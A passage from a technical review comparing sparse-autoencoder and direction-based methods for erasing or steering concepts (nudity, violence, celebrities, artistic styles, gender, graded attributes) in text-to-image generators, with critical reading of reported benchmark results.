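| FLUX.1-dev, nudity | 23 of 24 (T5) | 65,536 | I2P | Pictures |

A different text encoder needs its own autoencoder. The first two rows use the same text encoder, but Kim and Ghadiyaram still trained a new autoencoder for style. It had 16 times as many features, and they trained it on prompts that ChatGPT had written about the specific styles they wanted to control.

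The difference in size may not matter much. When they tried autoencoders with up to 49,152 features for nudity, the share of pictures with nudity stayed between 0.36% and 0.53%. So one large autoencoder might handle both tasks if its training prompts covered both, but they didn't report testing this.

A bigger concern is that the safety autoencoder learned its features from I2P, which was also the main test set. Based on the paper's figures for training length, it went through each prompt more than a hundred times. This is less serious than training a classifier on its test data, because the autoencoder was trained without nudity labels. It also worked on adversarial prompts from other sources, so the overlap probably doesn't explain the result for nudity. But an autoencoder trained on I2P should have good features for nudity, so this result is weak evidence that the method would work for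 concepts that rarely or never appear in the training prompts.

Suppose the training prompts in the example never mentioned sepia, and the phrase "sepia tone" has the hidden state (0, −2, 1). The beach and snow features would have negative activations, which ReLU sets to zero. Only the nudity feature would be active, with an activation of 1, so the decoded phrase would be (0, 0, 1). Adding it would introduce a little nudity and no sepia. In a real autoencoder with thousands of features, the more likely failure is that a missing concept activates the features of similar concepts. A rare breed of dog might activate features for dogs in general, and removing the breed would then affect all dogs.

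Kim and Ghadiyaram's own explanation of the SDXL-Turbo results supports this concern. They were surprised that an autoencoder trained on I2P could control weather and composition, and suggest that it learned these concepts because I2P prompts contain terms such as "winter" and "full shot". I2P consists of real users' prompts, so it covers many everyday subjects. A proper test would be to delete every prompt that mentions a concept, train the autoencoder on the rest and then try to steer that concept.

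Steering could also work for a concept that none of the features represents, because with the Top-$k$ step off, many features can combine to approximate the phrase's hidden states. This would be roughly the same as adding the phrase's embedding directly, without an autoencoder. Kim and Ghadiyaram tried this simpler method on adversarial prompts and report that it removed nudity less completely or damaged the pictures, but they show only example pictures, so it is hard to tell how much the autoencoder contributes. An autoencoder that copies the phrase more closely can handle more concepts but isolates each one less.

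Other researchers have used broader training data. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) describes an autoencoder trained on the outputs of the second-to-last layer of Stable Diffusion's text encoder for a large collection of prompts. The paper steers with individual features instead of a whole phrase. *SAEdit* (2025) applies the same idea to T5, but trains on the encoder's final output because the image generator receives that output.

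### Tying a concept to one feature

Steering with a phrase uses every feature that the phrase activates, whereas He, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Neuron Works*, try to find the one feature responsible for a concept. Their "neuron" is a feature of an autoencoder, not a neuron of the text encoder. They trained the autoencoder on the ninth layer of Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder. The 30,000 training texts came from I2P and from the prompts with high NSFW scores in DiffusionDB, a large collection of users' prompts.

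To find the feature for a concept, the researchers had a language model write 100 pairs of prompts, such as "A photo of a naked woman, hyperrealistic 8k" and the same prompt without "naked". They discarded every feature active in the harmless prompts and ranked the rest by how often and how strongly they were active in the explicit ones. For nudity, feature 2755 ranked first.

This is a better contrast than the one behind AEIOU because the two prompts in a pair usually share the same style and subject. Labels are still needed to choose a feature, but not to compute a direction.

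The method then subtracts a fixed amount of that feature's direction from every prompt. With a strength of 0.8 in the earlier example, it would subtract 0.8 × 5 = 4 from the nudity feature and leave everything else unchanged. The prompt at (3, 1, 4) would become (3, 1, 0), with "woman" intact. The harmless prompt at (3, 1, 0) would become (3, 1, −4), so the method also changes prompts that have nothing to remove.

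Subtracting a single feature reduced the number of body parts that a nudity detector found on I2P from 646 to 25. More than half of the original detections were feet, bellies and armpits. Without these, the number fell from 304 to 7. Subtracting the top 20 features instead lowered the total only slightly more, to 17. The CLIP score on COCO captions fell from 31.3 to 31.0, so general damage to the pictures probably doesn't explain the drop in detections. He et al. conclude that a single feature can control nudity, and their results support that conclusion for this text encoder.

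We can't tell from the reported results whether He and colleagues' method is better than Concept Steerers, even though both papers report nudity in 17.8% of the unsteered pictures from I2P. He and colleagues reduced this to 1.5%, and Kim and Ghadiyaram to 0.36%. But the papers' figures for other methods differ by much more than that, so their evaluations must differ in some important way. The erasure method ESD leaves nudity in 2.9% of pictures in one paper and 14.0% in the other, and for UCE the figures are 0.9% and 10.3%.

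The single feature was less effective in other tests:

| Test | Unchanged generator | One feature subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Violence, I2P | 40.1% | 17.7% |
| Nudity, Ring-A-Bell attack | 83.1% | 6.3% |
| Nudity, P4D attack | 98.7% | 42.6% |

Two of the older methods that He and colleagues tested left less violence, at 14.2% and 16.7%. The feature that He and colleagues removed may also represent blood rather than violence in general, since all five of the violence pairs they print are about blood, such as a bleeding warrior and a bloody knife. If so, a picture of a beating without blood might pass unchanged.

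The paper also reports removing guns and knives, but it shows only pictures. This is the closest it comes to testing ordinary objects. Some of the pairs used to find these features are poor. One replaces "A pocket knife with red scales" with "A pocket with red scales", which changes the subject as well as removing the knife.

An unsupervised autoencoder doesn't guarantee that each concept gets exactly one feature. *SAEmnesia* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) describes a common problem called feature splitting, in which several features respond to the same concept. Removing the concept then requires finding the right combination of features, some of which may also serve related concepts. *SAEmnesia* solves this by adding labels during training that tie each concept to one chosen feature. However, its autoencoder is applied to the image generator's cross-attention layers, so the results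 don't show whether the same training would work in a text encoder.

The adversarial results raise a broader objection to working in the text encoder. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PEAK*, argue that this only breaks the link between words and a visual concept, so an attacker who finds another way to ask can still get the generator to draw it. A user who runs an open model can also remove the autoencoder. PEAK instead trains an autoencoder on the image generator's activations and uses its features to guide permanent changes to the generator's weights. This reduced the average success rate of three kinds of attack from 97% to 6%. P4D's 43% success rate against the single-feature method fits PEAK's argument, although Kim and Ghadiyaram report only 2% for the same attack. Part of that gap comes from the evaluation, because they also report a much lower P4D success rate against the older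 method RECE than He and colleagues do (22% compared with 65%).

### Assigning features in advance

In *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) decide in advance what each feature will represent, so they don't have to search for features. They tested this on the T5 prompt embeddings of Stable Diffusion 3.5.

They listed concepts, including blond hair, blue eyes, sitting, a gun and a coffee cup, and wrote about 1,500 prompts that combine them. Each concept gets its own block of ten numbers. The code for a prompt contains the blocks of the concepts that the prompt mentions and zeros everywhere else. Training adjusts the blocks and a decoder together so that the decoder turns each code into the real embedding of its prompt. A concept has the same ten numbers in every prompt that mentions it, which pushes the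 decoder to represent it consistently.

Images are then edited by changing the code. For example, the researchers turn brown hair blond by setting the block for brown hair to zero and filling in the block for blond hair. They left certain combinations out of the training prompts, such as blond hair with blue eyes in particular settings, to check whether the blocks could combine in new ways. They inspected more than 50 pictures, and the hair colour was right in all of them. They also show pictures in which they removed a gun or replaced it with a cup of coffee.

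This is direct evidence that one can edit harmless attributes in T5's output without changing the prompt, but the test is a very favourable one. El Harzli and colleagues acknowledge that hair colour may be an easy case and that the edits sometimes changed other parts of the picture. Their example prompts also share one template, which begins with phrases such as "A blond girl with blue eyes". The decoder produces the entire embedding at once, so it could learn what changes at the position where the hair colour always appears, which might not help with a prompt that mentions blond hair near the end.

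The method can also edit only the concepts on its list, so it lacks the main attraction of sparse autoencoders. As tested, it can't accept a new prompt, because it has a decoder but no encoder, and every edit starts from the code of a known combination of concepts. The researchers explain how to add an encoder but did not train one.

### Comparison with simple directions

None of these experiments tests whether a sparse autoencoder outperforms a direction computed from labelled prompts in the same text encoder. The best evidence is indirect and comes from language models that write text. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, compares methods on 500 concepts in two versions of Google's Gemma 2. One method is the difference of means, the simpler alternative to LDA.

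The detection test measures how well each method recognises texts that contain a concept. In the steering test, another language model rates the altered model's answers from 0 to 2 on fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. The overall score combines the three ratings so that a low rating on any of them lowers it sharply.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
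| Difference of means | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Linear classifier | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| SAE feature chosen by its existing label | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| Light fine-tuning (LoRA) | – | 0.62 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The difference of means beat the autoencoder at both tasks, using only 144 training examples per concept. Choosing features with labelled examples made the autoencoder nearly as good at detection, so many of its features were useful but had poor labels. Choosing features this way did not improve steering. The linear classifier was among the best methods at detection but worse than the autoencoder at steering, which supports the earlier point that the best direction for detecting a concept may be a poor one for changing it.

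The detection scores should be read with some caution, because a program that only counted words scored 0.91. The choice of concepts also favoured the autoencoder in one respect, because they came from the existing list of labels for its features. The benchmark therefore didn't test any concept that the autoencoder had no feature for.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that AxBench underestimated sparse autoencoders because their features were poorly labelled. They relabelled the features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts by topic. For example, a feature was labelled "baseball" if it was active in posts with that tag and inactive in others. With these labels, steering came close to light fine-tuning on several of the sites, though it remained behind prompting.

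This is a real improvement, but it doesn't show that a sparse autoencoder will have a good feature for a concept chosen in advance, which is what someone removing a particular concept from an image generator needs. Jørgensen and Hansen excluded topics with fewer than 50 posts and kept only the 50 best matches between features and topics, so they were naming features that already worked.

Jørgensen and Hansen point out that training rewards an autoencoder for rebuilding common patterns, so frequent topics are more likely to get their own features. They suspect this is partly why the 50-post minimum helped. In a text encoder, nudity and winter are common enough to benefit, but an obscure painter or a private person probably isn't. For rare concepts, labelled prompts and a direction computed for that concept may still be the better choice.

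## Removing named people, artistic styles and objects without harming similar ones

A method that removes Barack Obama should still let users generate images of Joe Biden, and one that removes Van Gogh's style should leave other painters' styles alone. This is harder than removing nudity because the target shares so much with the concepts that should survive. Obama and Biden are both American presidents who usually appear in dark suits, so a text encoder probably uses many of the same features for them.

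*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that removing "red car" from a generator also affected its pictures of a red bus, and that removing "car" left red cars intact. Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, blame much of the damage to similar concepts on methods that treat the target's identity and the visual structure it shares with other things as one signal. According to *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), changing only the part of the picture where the target appears doesn't solve the problem, because the method still has to know what to preserve there. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) points out that most benchmarks concentrate on how thoroughly a concept disappears and barely test similar concepts.

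### Checking for the target first

In *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing*, Tian, Nan and colleagues (2025) protect other concepts by leaving most prompts alone. Their method, Interpret then Deactivate (ItD), uses a sparse autoencoder on the hidden states at layer 8 of Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder. They trained the autoencoder on 57,000 texts, made up of COCO captions and various sentence templates filled with the names of 200 celebrities and 200 artists.

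To find the features for Obama, ItD lists those that his name activates most strongly. It then drops every feature that also appears on the list for a concept it should preserve. If Obama's list contains features for Obama, presidents and men, and Jimmy Carter's contains features for Carter, presidents and men, only the Obama feature remains. To remove several people, ItD combines their lists, which requires no further training.

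ItD multiplies the remaining features by a negative number, such as −2, and rebuilds the hidden states. This also reveals whether the prompt contained a target. If the Obama feature has an activation of 4, it becomes −8, and the rebuilt hidden state ends up far from the original. In a prompt about Carter, the Obama feature is 0 and stays 0, so the two versions nearly match. ItD then discards the rebuilt version and passes on the original. (The printed rule doesn't specify which outcome means that a target is present, but this reading fits the researchers' tests of different strengths.)

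Tian and colleagues removed 50 celebrities at once. A celebrity-recognition program identified none of them in the new pictures, but it still identified the other 100 celebrities 89.1% of the time, the same rate as with the unmodified generator. The older method ESD left 7.3% of the targets recognisable and cut recognition of the other celebrities to 10.4%. MACE left 3.3% of the targets recognisable, and the program still identified the other celebrities 84.6% of the time.

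They also removed 100 artistic styles. The CLIP score fell from 29.7 to 19.9 for the targets and stayed at 29.0 for 100 other styles. MACE preserved the other styles almost as well, but it reduced recognition of the 100 celebrities to 10.8%, although the removal targeted only styles.

These results are excellent, but the test of selectivity was easy. The 100 celebrities and 100 styles that were preserved were the same ones Tian and colleagues had used to exclude shared features, and the autoencoder's training data also included their names. The results don't show whether a user could still generate someone who was neither a target nor on the list to preserve. The training data named about 50 such celebrities, so Tian and colleagues could easily have tested this.

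The best evidence on unfamiliar prompts comes from 10,000 prompts from real users that the autoencoder had not seen. At sufficient strength, ItD correctly left more than 95% of them alone. But most of these prompts probably had little in common with the targets, and Tian and colleagues don't test prompts that name both a target and someone the model should still depict, such as a request for a picture of Obama with Biden.

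Removing a style sometimes changed the subject too. When Tian and colleagues tried different layers, removing an artist's style at layers 6 to 10 produced a photo of a person, though the original picture had no people in it. This is possibly because the artist's name still indicates a person after the style is removed. *SharedSAE* (2026) reports a similar shift inside the image generator, where suppressing the features for a horse can push the picture towards a person.

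Tian and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder to remove explicit content. With it, a nudity detector found 18 exposed body parts in pictures generated from I2P prompts, down from 743. But the CLIP score on COCO captions also fell, from 31.0 to 30.4, whereas removing celebrities had not changed it. So the method must have altered some harmless pictures, which suggests that nudity is harder to separate from ordinary content than a person's name is.

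### Correcting each token in proportion

Shivam, Adjeroh and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning*, remove one person at a time and measure the effect on four similar people, or neighbours. Their eight targets are two politicians (Barack Obama and Joe Biden), two technology executives (Elon Musk and Bill Gates), two footballers (Lionel Messi and Cristiano Ronaldo) and two actors (Bradley Cooper and Scarlett Johansson). Obama's neighbours, for example, are Biden, Donald Trump, Narendra Modi and Abraham Lincoln.

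Their method, Counterfactual Feature Steering (CFS), uses an autoencoder on layer 9 of the same text encoder. They trained it on 4,000 prompts about 100 celebrities. To remove Obama, CFS divides these prompts into those that name him and those that don't, and scores each feature $i$:

$$S_i = \frac{\text{average of } (\mu_i^{f} - \lambda\,\mu_i^{r})}{\text{average of } (\sigma_i^{f} + \sigma_i^{r}) + \varepsilon}$$

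Here $\mu_i^f$ and $\sigma_i^f$ are the mean and standard deviation of the feature's activation in prompts that name Obama, and $\mu_i^r$ and $\sigma_i^r$ are the same for the other prompts. The averages run over token positions. The constant $\lambda$ sets how heavily activity in the other prompts counts against a feature, and the tiny number $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. As in linear discriminant analysis, a feature scores highly if its activation differs between the groups and varies little within them.

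CFS keeps the 48 features with the highest scores. At each token position, the direction $d$ is the difference between the two groups' mean activations, and $\hat{d}$ is the same direction scaled to length 1. For a new prompt with feature activations $z$, the method measures how far each token lies towards the target and removes a share $s$ of that amount:

$$\alpha = \max\big((z - \mu^{r})\cdot \hat{d},\; 0\big), \qquad z' = z - s\,\alpha\,\hat{d}$$

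Suppose only two features matter, one for Obama and one for American presidents. Their mean activations are (4, 4) in prompts that name Obama and (0, 1) in other prompts. The difference is (4, 3), which has length 5, so $\hat{d}$ is (0.8, 0.6). If an "Obama" token has activations (5, 4), subtracting the mean of the other prompts gives (5, 3), so $\alpha$ = 5 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.6 = 5.8. At full strength ($s = 1$), CFS subtracts 5.8 × (0.8, 0.6) = (4.64, 3.48) from the token's activations.

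| Token | Activations before | $\alpha$ | Activations after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Obama" | (5, 4) | 5.8 | (0.36, 0.52) |
| "Biden" | (0, 3) | 1.2 | (−0.96, 2.28) |
| "Messi" | (0, 0) | 0 (was −0.6) | (0, 0) |

Messi is unaffected. Biden changes a little because he shares the president feature with the person being removed. A method that subtracted the same amount from every token would have moved Biden to (−4.64, −0.48). A proportional correction therefore reduces the damage to similar concepts but doesn't prevent it.

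Shivam and colleagues compared CFS with six other methods, including Concept Steerers, which adds the same vector to every prompt. ESD and UCE change the generator's weights, while SLD, SAeUron and One-Step intervene while it is making the picture. The table gives the average percentage drop in CLIP score at full strength, for prompts about the target and for all other prompts. The last column shows how much more the target's face changed than the neighbours' faces, measured with the face-recognition model ArcFace.

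| Method | Drop for the target | Drop for other prompts | Extra change in the target's face |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFS | 30.6% | 1.1% | 0.64 |
| UCE | 23.5% | 3.7% | 0.54 |
| SAeUron | 45.0% | 25.5% | 0.30 |
| ESD | 39.4% | 13.2% | 0.14 |
| One-Step | 43.8% | 33.7% | 0.14 |
| SLD | 1.0% | 2.5% | 0.09 |
| Concept Steerers | 47.9% | 44.7% | −0.08 |

CFS affected the target less than four of the other methods did, but it affected everything else far less. "Full strength" means something different for each method, so the comparison is unfair to those whose strongest setting is excessive. At its best setting, Concept Steerers came close to CFS on the difference between the two drops (0.279 compared with 0.296). The face results still clearly favour CFS. They use each adjustable method's best setting by CLIP score, at which Concept Steerers changed the neighbours' faces slightly more than the target's.

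A separate check measured how similar faces were before and after removal, where 1 means identical. The average similarity was 0.16 for targets and 0.76 for neighbours, so the neighbours' faces changed but probably remained recognisable. Even without removal, pictures of the same person from different prompts had a similarity of only 0.15 to 0.66. The samples were small (38 target faces and 56 neighbours' faces). ArcFace detected no face in 21% of the target pictures, so CFS sometimes spoiled the face instead of replacing it with another.

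CFS also responds to descriptions that don't name the person. "CEO of Tesla" produced 63% of the signal that "Elon Musk" did, and "Founded SpaceX" produced 55%, while the signal for Bill Gates stayed low. This is good evidence that the direction represents something about the person beyond the name. Ronaldo and Messi were harder to separate because their directions overlapped more.

How well CFS works may depend on where the name appears in the prompt. CFS computes its averages separately for each token position, and the researchers' prompts put the name in similar places. If someone mentioned Obama at the end of a long sentence, CFS might have a poor direction for that position. The researchers don't report testing this.

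In the same paper, Shivam and colleagues also applied the same proportional correction directly to the hidden states, without an autoencoder, a comparison missing from the earlier autoencoder studies. This removed targets slightly better and gave a slightly better overall CLIP result (0.391 compared with 0.381). But the faces of similar people kept a similarity of only 0.72, compared with 0.85 with the autoencoder. A plain direction is therefore enough to remove a person, but the autoencoder does less harm to similar people.

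Removing a person also seems to take more features than removing nudity. In tests on Musk, CFS had almost no effect with ten features or fewer, whereas He and colleagues removed most nudity with one. This may be partly due to the scoring formula. With the chosen $\lambda$ of 0.1, a feature that is equally active in both groups can still score highly, although it contributes nothing to the direction. With $\lambda$ at 1, 20 features were enough.

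The evidence beyond named people is weaker. CFS reduced the share of I2P pictures with nudity from 17.8% to 0.47%, and on adversarial prompts from 85–96% to 4–17%. The removal is strong, but Shivam and colleagues didn't measure the effect on concepts close to nudity. For Van Gogh's style, they show only example pictures, in which the style fades while the bedroom or sunflowers keep their layout. They used the same correction formula in each domain but trained separate autoencoders for people, nudity and styles, so the learned features may not carry over.

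### Protecting what the target shares with harmless content

In the example above, Biden lost part of the president feature because the direction for Obama included it. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this in *OrthoEraser* by first removing the shared part from the direction. They don't name the network they alter, but its 768-number activations and its attention between prompt tokens match Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder.

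OrthoEraser first finds the autoencoder features that are more active in unsafe prompts than in matching safe ones. It subtracts these features from the hidden state, runs the result through the autoencoder again and checks which harmless features changed most. Those are the features that a simple subtraction would damage. The method then removes from the unsafe direction everything that lies along them:

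$$d^{*} = (I - P)\,d$$

The matrix $P$ projects onto the space that the protected features span, and $I$ is the identity matrix. If the president feature were protected in the Obama example and the two features were at right angles, the direction (0.8, 0.6) would become (0.8, 0). Biden's token would keep its full activation of 3. But Obama's token would also keep its president activation of 4, so the picture might show some other president.

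The same trade-off may have affected the real experiment. Shi and colleagues had to subtract three times the remaining direction to remove nudity completely, perhaps because some of the nudity lay in the protected part. At higher strengths, the pictures began to change in other ways.

At this setting, a nudity detector found 5 body parts on I2P, down from 646, while suppressing the unsafe features directly left 17. The CLIP score on COCO captions barely changed (31.34 to 31.33), whereas direct suppression lowered it to 30.87. Suppressing only the shared features left 604 detections and made harmless pictures much worse, which supports the idea that these features mostly carry harmless content. Violence was again harder to remove, falling only from 40.1% to 15.6% of pictures.

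This is a promising way to preserve similar concepts, but Shi and colleagues tested it only on nudity and violence. Their harmless prompts were COCO captions, which are much less similar to prompts about nudity than prompts about Biden are to prompts about Obama.

### Replacing the layer after the text encoder

*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (Kumar, Joly and colleagues, 2026) presents BLOCK, a method that intervenes at the layer passing the text encoder's output to the image generator. ItD, CFS and, apparently, OrthoEraser alter hidden states inside a CLIP text encoder. BLOCK alters only the finished output, so it provides no evidence about the encoder's inner layers. But it works on much newer generators: Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1-dev and two sizes of Infinity. Infinity builds a picture piece by piece instead of removing noise.

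BLOCK replaces this layer with a transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder turns each input into a few active features, but it learns to reproduce the original layer's output instead of its own input. To remove Van Gogh, BLOCK finds every feature that the tokens of his name activate. It then rewrites what those features contribute, so that the name produces the same output as an empty prompt.

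Suppose "Gogh" activates one feature at 4, and an empty prompt activates a different feature at 2. BLOCK replaces the Van Gogh feature's output vector with the empty-prompt feature's vector, scaled by 2/4, so an activation of 4 now contributes what the empty-prompt feature would at 2. But if "Monet" activates the Van Gogh feature at 3, his style loses that feature's original contribution too. BLOCK doesn't exclude shared features as ItD does, so its selectivity depends on how few transcoder features the concepts share.

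Kumar and colleagues tested 10 styles and 20 kinds of object, using the vision-language model LLaVA to identify the style or object in each picture. To check LLaVA's accuracy, two human raters also judged 100 pictures. The raters agreed with each other on 89, and LLaVA agreed with them on 84 of those. The table shows how often LLaVA recognised each concept before and after removal.

| Generator | Target style | Other styles | Target object | Other objects |
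|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 62% → 30% | 62% → 67% | 94% → 32% | 94% → 93% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 32% → 11% | 32% → 36% | 95% → 7% | 95% → 97% |
| Infinity-2B | 39% → 13% | 39% → 40% | 96% → 9% | 96% → 85% |
| Infinity-8B | 63% → 15% | 63% → 64% | 96% → 10% | 96% → 96% |

FLUX.1 often fails to produce the requested style even when unmodified, so removal scores must be compared with that baseline. Kumar and colleagues report a style-removal rate of 88.6% for BLOCK on FLUX.1, but the unmodified model would score about 68%. UCE scored 67% on FLUX.1, so it had no measurable effect.

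Objects disappeared more completely than styles, possibly because an object or a famous person occupies a well-defined part of the picture, while a style affects colour, tone and brushwork everywhere. *Empty SPACE* (2026), which works in the generator's cross-attention layers, suggests this explanation. Part of the difference in BLOCK's results may also come from the test. LLaVA chose from about ten styles but 20 objects, so a random guess would name the target style more often.

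Removal left other styles and objects largely intact, except in Infinity-2B, where recognition of other objects fell by 11 points. But Kumar and colleagues chose styles that look very different, such as cartoon, Byzantine and bricks. Preserving a cartoon style after removing Van Gogh's is much easier than preserving another Post-Impressionist's. The objects include some closer pairs, such as dogs and bears, but the paper's averages don't show the results for those pairs.

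BLOCK's clearest advantage is in removing several concepts one after another. Each removal rewrites its own features, so removing ten concepts one by one gives the same result as removing them together. UCE and LOCOEDIT repeatedly edit the same weights, and their errors accumulate. With ten objects removed in sequence, BLOCK's average score for removal and preservation stayed above 70% on every generator, while LOCOEDIT's fell by more than 30 points on two of them.

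BLOCK did less well on styles missing from the transcoder's training prompts. Kumar and colleagues trained a transcoder for Stable Diffusion 3.5 on five of the ten styles. After removal, LLaVA recognised 29% of target styles from the training set and 47% of those outside it. The unmodified average was 62%, so BLOCK had only a small effect on unfamiliar styles. Recognition of the styles that should survive also fell, from 70% to 51%. This supports the earlier concern that an autoencoder has good features mainly for concepts in its training data.

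Because the method works at the encoder's output, Kumar and colleagues had to replace two layers in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, where a second layer also gives the generator a summary of the prompt. For the same reason, each generator needs its own transcoder, which takes 10 to 100 minutes to train.

Kumar and colleagues argue that BLOCK is harder to undo than a separate autoencoder, because it replaces a layer the generator needs. This would help a developer who releases only the altered version, but if the original model is already public, a user could copy the original layer back from it.

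### Gender and professions

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) apply a similar method to gender in *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder*. They want to stop requests for a plumber from nearly always producing a man, without removing gender altogether, so that a request for a female plumber still produces a woman.

The method uses an autoencoder trained on the end token's hidden state at CLIP's second-to-last layer, with 257,478 short biographies of people in 28 professions as training data. For each profession, the gender direction is the average feature activation in men's biographies minus the average in women's. The method subtracts a small multiple of this direction at the job word, so, like AEIOU, it assumes that a direction learned at the end token also works at other positions. For a profession outside the list, it combines the 28 directions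 according to how similar they are to the new job word.

When a prompt stated the person's gender, Stable Diffusion 1.4 got it wrong 0.84% of the time before the change and 0.06% afterwards, so the method didn't erase gender. But it barely reduced gender bias. In a test with ten pictures for each of 83 professions and no stated gender, the more common gender in each profession made up an average of 85.2% of the pictures before the change and 83.5% afterwards. A balanced generator would average about 62%, because ten pictures rarely split five to five by chance, so the method removed less than a tenth of the excess over that level.

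The imbalance fell by more than 6% in the larger generator SDXL, but the Inception Score, a standard measure of picture quality, dropped from 13.8 to 10.3. SDXL also began to get some stated genders wrong.

The printed formula may help explain the weak result, because it always subtracts the male-minus-female direction and so moves every profession towards women. That should help with plumbers, but it would make the pictures of nurses less balanced if the generator already draws most of them as women. A method for balancing the pictures has to account for which way each profession leans.

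The study treats gender as binary because the biographies it uses do. Wu and colleagues also don't compare their separate gender directions for each profession with a single direction for all professions, so it is unclear whether the encoder represents gender the same way for a nurse as for a plumber.

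## Concepts that do not follow a single straight direction

AEIOU assumes that one straight direction in each head can represent a concept. A concept may pass a linear test and still break this assumption when its strength is varied. For example, recognising coily hair only requires a direction along which it scores higher than other hair, but gradually turning straight hair into coily hair also requires intermediate stages, such as wavy hair, to lie along that direction.

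Suppose activations had only two numbers, with straight hair at (0, 0), wavy hair at (2, 2) and coily hair at (4, 0). The direction from straight to coily is (1, 0), and projecting the three points onto it gives scores of 0, 2 and 4. These scores are in the right order, and a threshold at 3 picks out coily hair. But moving halfway from straight to coily hair along this direction leads to (2, 0), 2 units away from wavy hair.

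A direction may therefore rank things correctly even if one cannot move along it. *On the rankability of visual embeddings* (2025) finds that a single axis can order pictures by an attribute, and that two or a handful of labelled examples are sometimes enough to find the axis. Wavy hair would be ranked correctly here even though it lies off the line.

### Attributes with stages in between

Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, looked for such bends in the image generator FLUX.1. They divided each of ten attributes into five ordered stages. For hair, the stages were straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily; for an insect, they ran from caterpillar to butterfly. The five prompts for each attribute differed only in the stage, and the images started from the same noise.

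They then measured how far the three middle stages lay from the line between the two ends, on a scale from 0 (on the line) to 1 (at right angles to it). Every middle stage was above 0.4 and most were above 0.7. Butt and colleagues take 0.7 to mean that at most 30% of the change lies along the line, which is true only if the scale uses squared lengths. With ordinary lengths, a value of 0.71 means that a stage moves as far along the line as away from it, as wavy hair does in the example.

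Some distance from the line is expected anyway, because each stage is described in different words. "Chrysalis" probably activates features that neither "caterpillar" nor "butterfly" does. Checking whether following a curve improves the pictures is a better test than measuring that distance.

Their method, KANSteer, learns such a curve, $\gamma$. One small network, $e$, reads an activation $x$ and estimates its position on the curve as a single number. A second network turns any position into a point on the curve. Training makes the differences between points on the curve match the differences between the stages, and it penalises positions that come out in the wrong order. To move an activation by an amount $\alpha$, KANSteer computes

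$$x' = x + \gamma\big(e(x) + \alpha\big) - \gamma\big(e(x)\big)$$

In the hair example, the curve $\gamma(z) = (z,\; z(4-z)/2)$ passes through all three points. Increasing $z$ by 2 from straight hair adds (2, 2), and increasing it by 2 again adds (2, −2). A straight direction would add (2, 0) both times.

The main measure of success was FID, for which lower is better. Here it compares the steered pictures with ones the same generator made when prompted directly for each stage, rather than with real pictures.

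| Generator and test | FID, straight direction | FID, curve |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-schnell, 1 step | 47.9 | 28.6 |
| FLUX.1-schnell, 4 steps | 38.2 | 28.3 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 46.7 | 33.8 |
| FLUX.1-schnell, learning from the first three stages only | 89.1 | 61.7 |

Both methods learned from the same stages and used the best strength for each one. As the strength increased, the straight direction tended to leave hair straight for a while and then suddenly make it curly, whereas the curve produced wavy hair in between.

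The curve still left 47% of the variation between stages unexplained on one-step FLUX.1-schnell, compared with 62% for the straight direction. Its advantage doesn't depend only on how much an attribute bends. Butt and colleagues describe human age as nearly straight, yet age showed one of the clearest gains on FLUX.1-dev. At the middle-aged stage, a measure of how much the whole picture changed fell from 0.49 to 0.14. This may be because KANSteer accounts for where each activation starts, which helps even on a gentle curve.

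All these activations come from the part of FLUX.1 that processes the image, so the finding may not hold for the text encoder. The generator's layers are nonlinear and could turn a straight path in the encoder's output into a curved one.

### Gradual changes from the text encoder

Experiments on the text encoder give more support to straight directions. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering*, Ekin and Gandelsman (2026) used a language model to write pairs of prompts such as "A portrait of a sad person" and "A portrait of a happy person". They computed the difference of means from the encoder's output for the words that differ, then added a multiple of it to the embedding of the relevant word in a user's prompt. This gradually changed attributes such as smiling and age, with results comparable to those of methods that train additional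 networks.

*Continuous, Subject-Specific Attribute Control in T2I Models by Identifying Semantic Directions* (2024) also achieved fine-grained control by shifting individual words' CLIP embeddings along fixed directions. CLIP embeddings can therefore take usable values between those of actual words.

Finding the right strengths takes extra work, because a small multiple of the direction may do nothing and a large one may change the whole picture. Ekin and Gandelsman's search generates pictures at several strengths and measures how different neighbouring pictures look. It adds strengths where the jumps are largest, moves the others to even out the gaps, and discards those that change the picture too little or too much. If a smile appears suddenly between strengths 4 and 5, the search places most of its strengths in that range. Some of the smoothness therefore comes from the spacing, and the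 straight path may still miss the embedding of "a slight smile", though this hardly matters to someone who only wants a working slider.

The direction also depends on the prompts. When the prompts for old age mostly described men, the age direction also changed the person's gender. Averaging only over words such as "young" and "old", in balanced pairs, reduced the problem.

AEIOU's subtraction combines the two approaches. It follows a straight line within each head, but the encoder then recomputes its later layers, which are nonlinear, so the final embedding can follow a curve as the subtraction gets stronger. The method does not ensure that this curve passes through the natural stages of a concept.

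### Concepts arranged in a circle

Some concepts have no opposite ends to draw a line between. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as a circle in calendar order, and the months in the same way.

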